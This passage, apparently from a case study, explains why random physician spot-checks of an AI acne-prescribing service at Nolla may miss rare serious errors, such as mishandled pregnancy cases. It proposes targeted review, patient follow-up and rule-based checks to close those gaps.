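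Even if the first 500 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because at that rate 500 clean reviews in a row would happen 5% of the time. With 200 patients a week, that would be more than one serious error every week. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean reviews. Collecting the remaining 2,500 through the weekly samples would take another 125 weeks, but the agreement lasts for 12 months.

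Random samples are particularly poor at finding problems that affect a small group. Some acne treatments, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable in pregnancy. If 1 patient in 200 were pregnant and the AI mishandled every such case, it would make about one of these errors a week, but the physician's sample would include one only every ten weeks on average. Even then, she might not recognise it, because if the AI had never asked about pregnancy, nothing in the patient's answers would look wrong.

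Nolla could reduce these gaps by having the physician review every patient in higher-risk groups and keeping the random sample for everyone else. It could also contact patients a few weeks later to ask about side effects and missed information. If it replaced the underlying model, it would need to repeat the early stages, because the first 500 reviews would cover only the old one. A rule-based program could check all 200 prescriptions each week for recorded allergies and other known reasons to avoid a drug, so the physician could focus on errors the rules can't detect.
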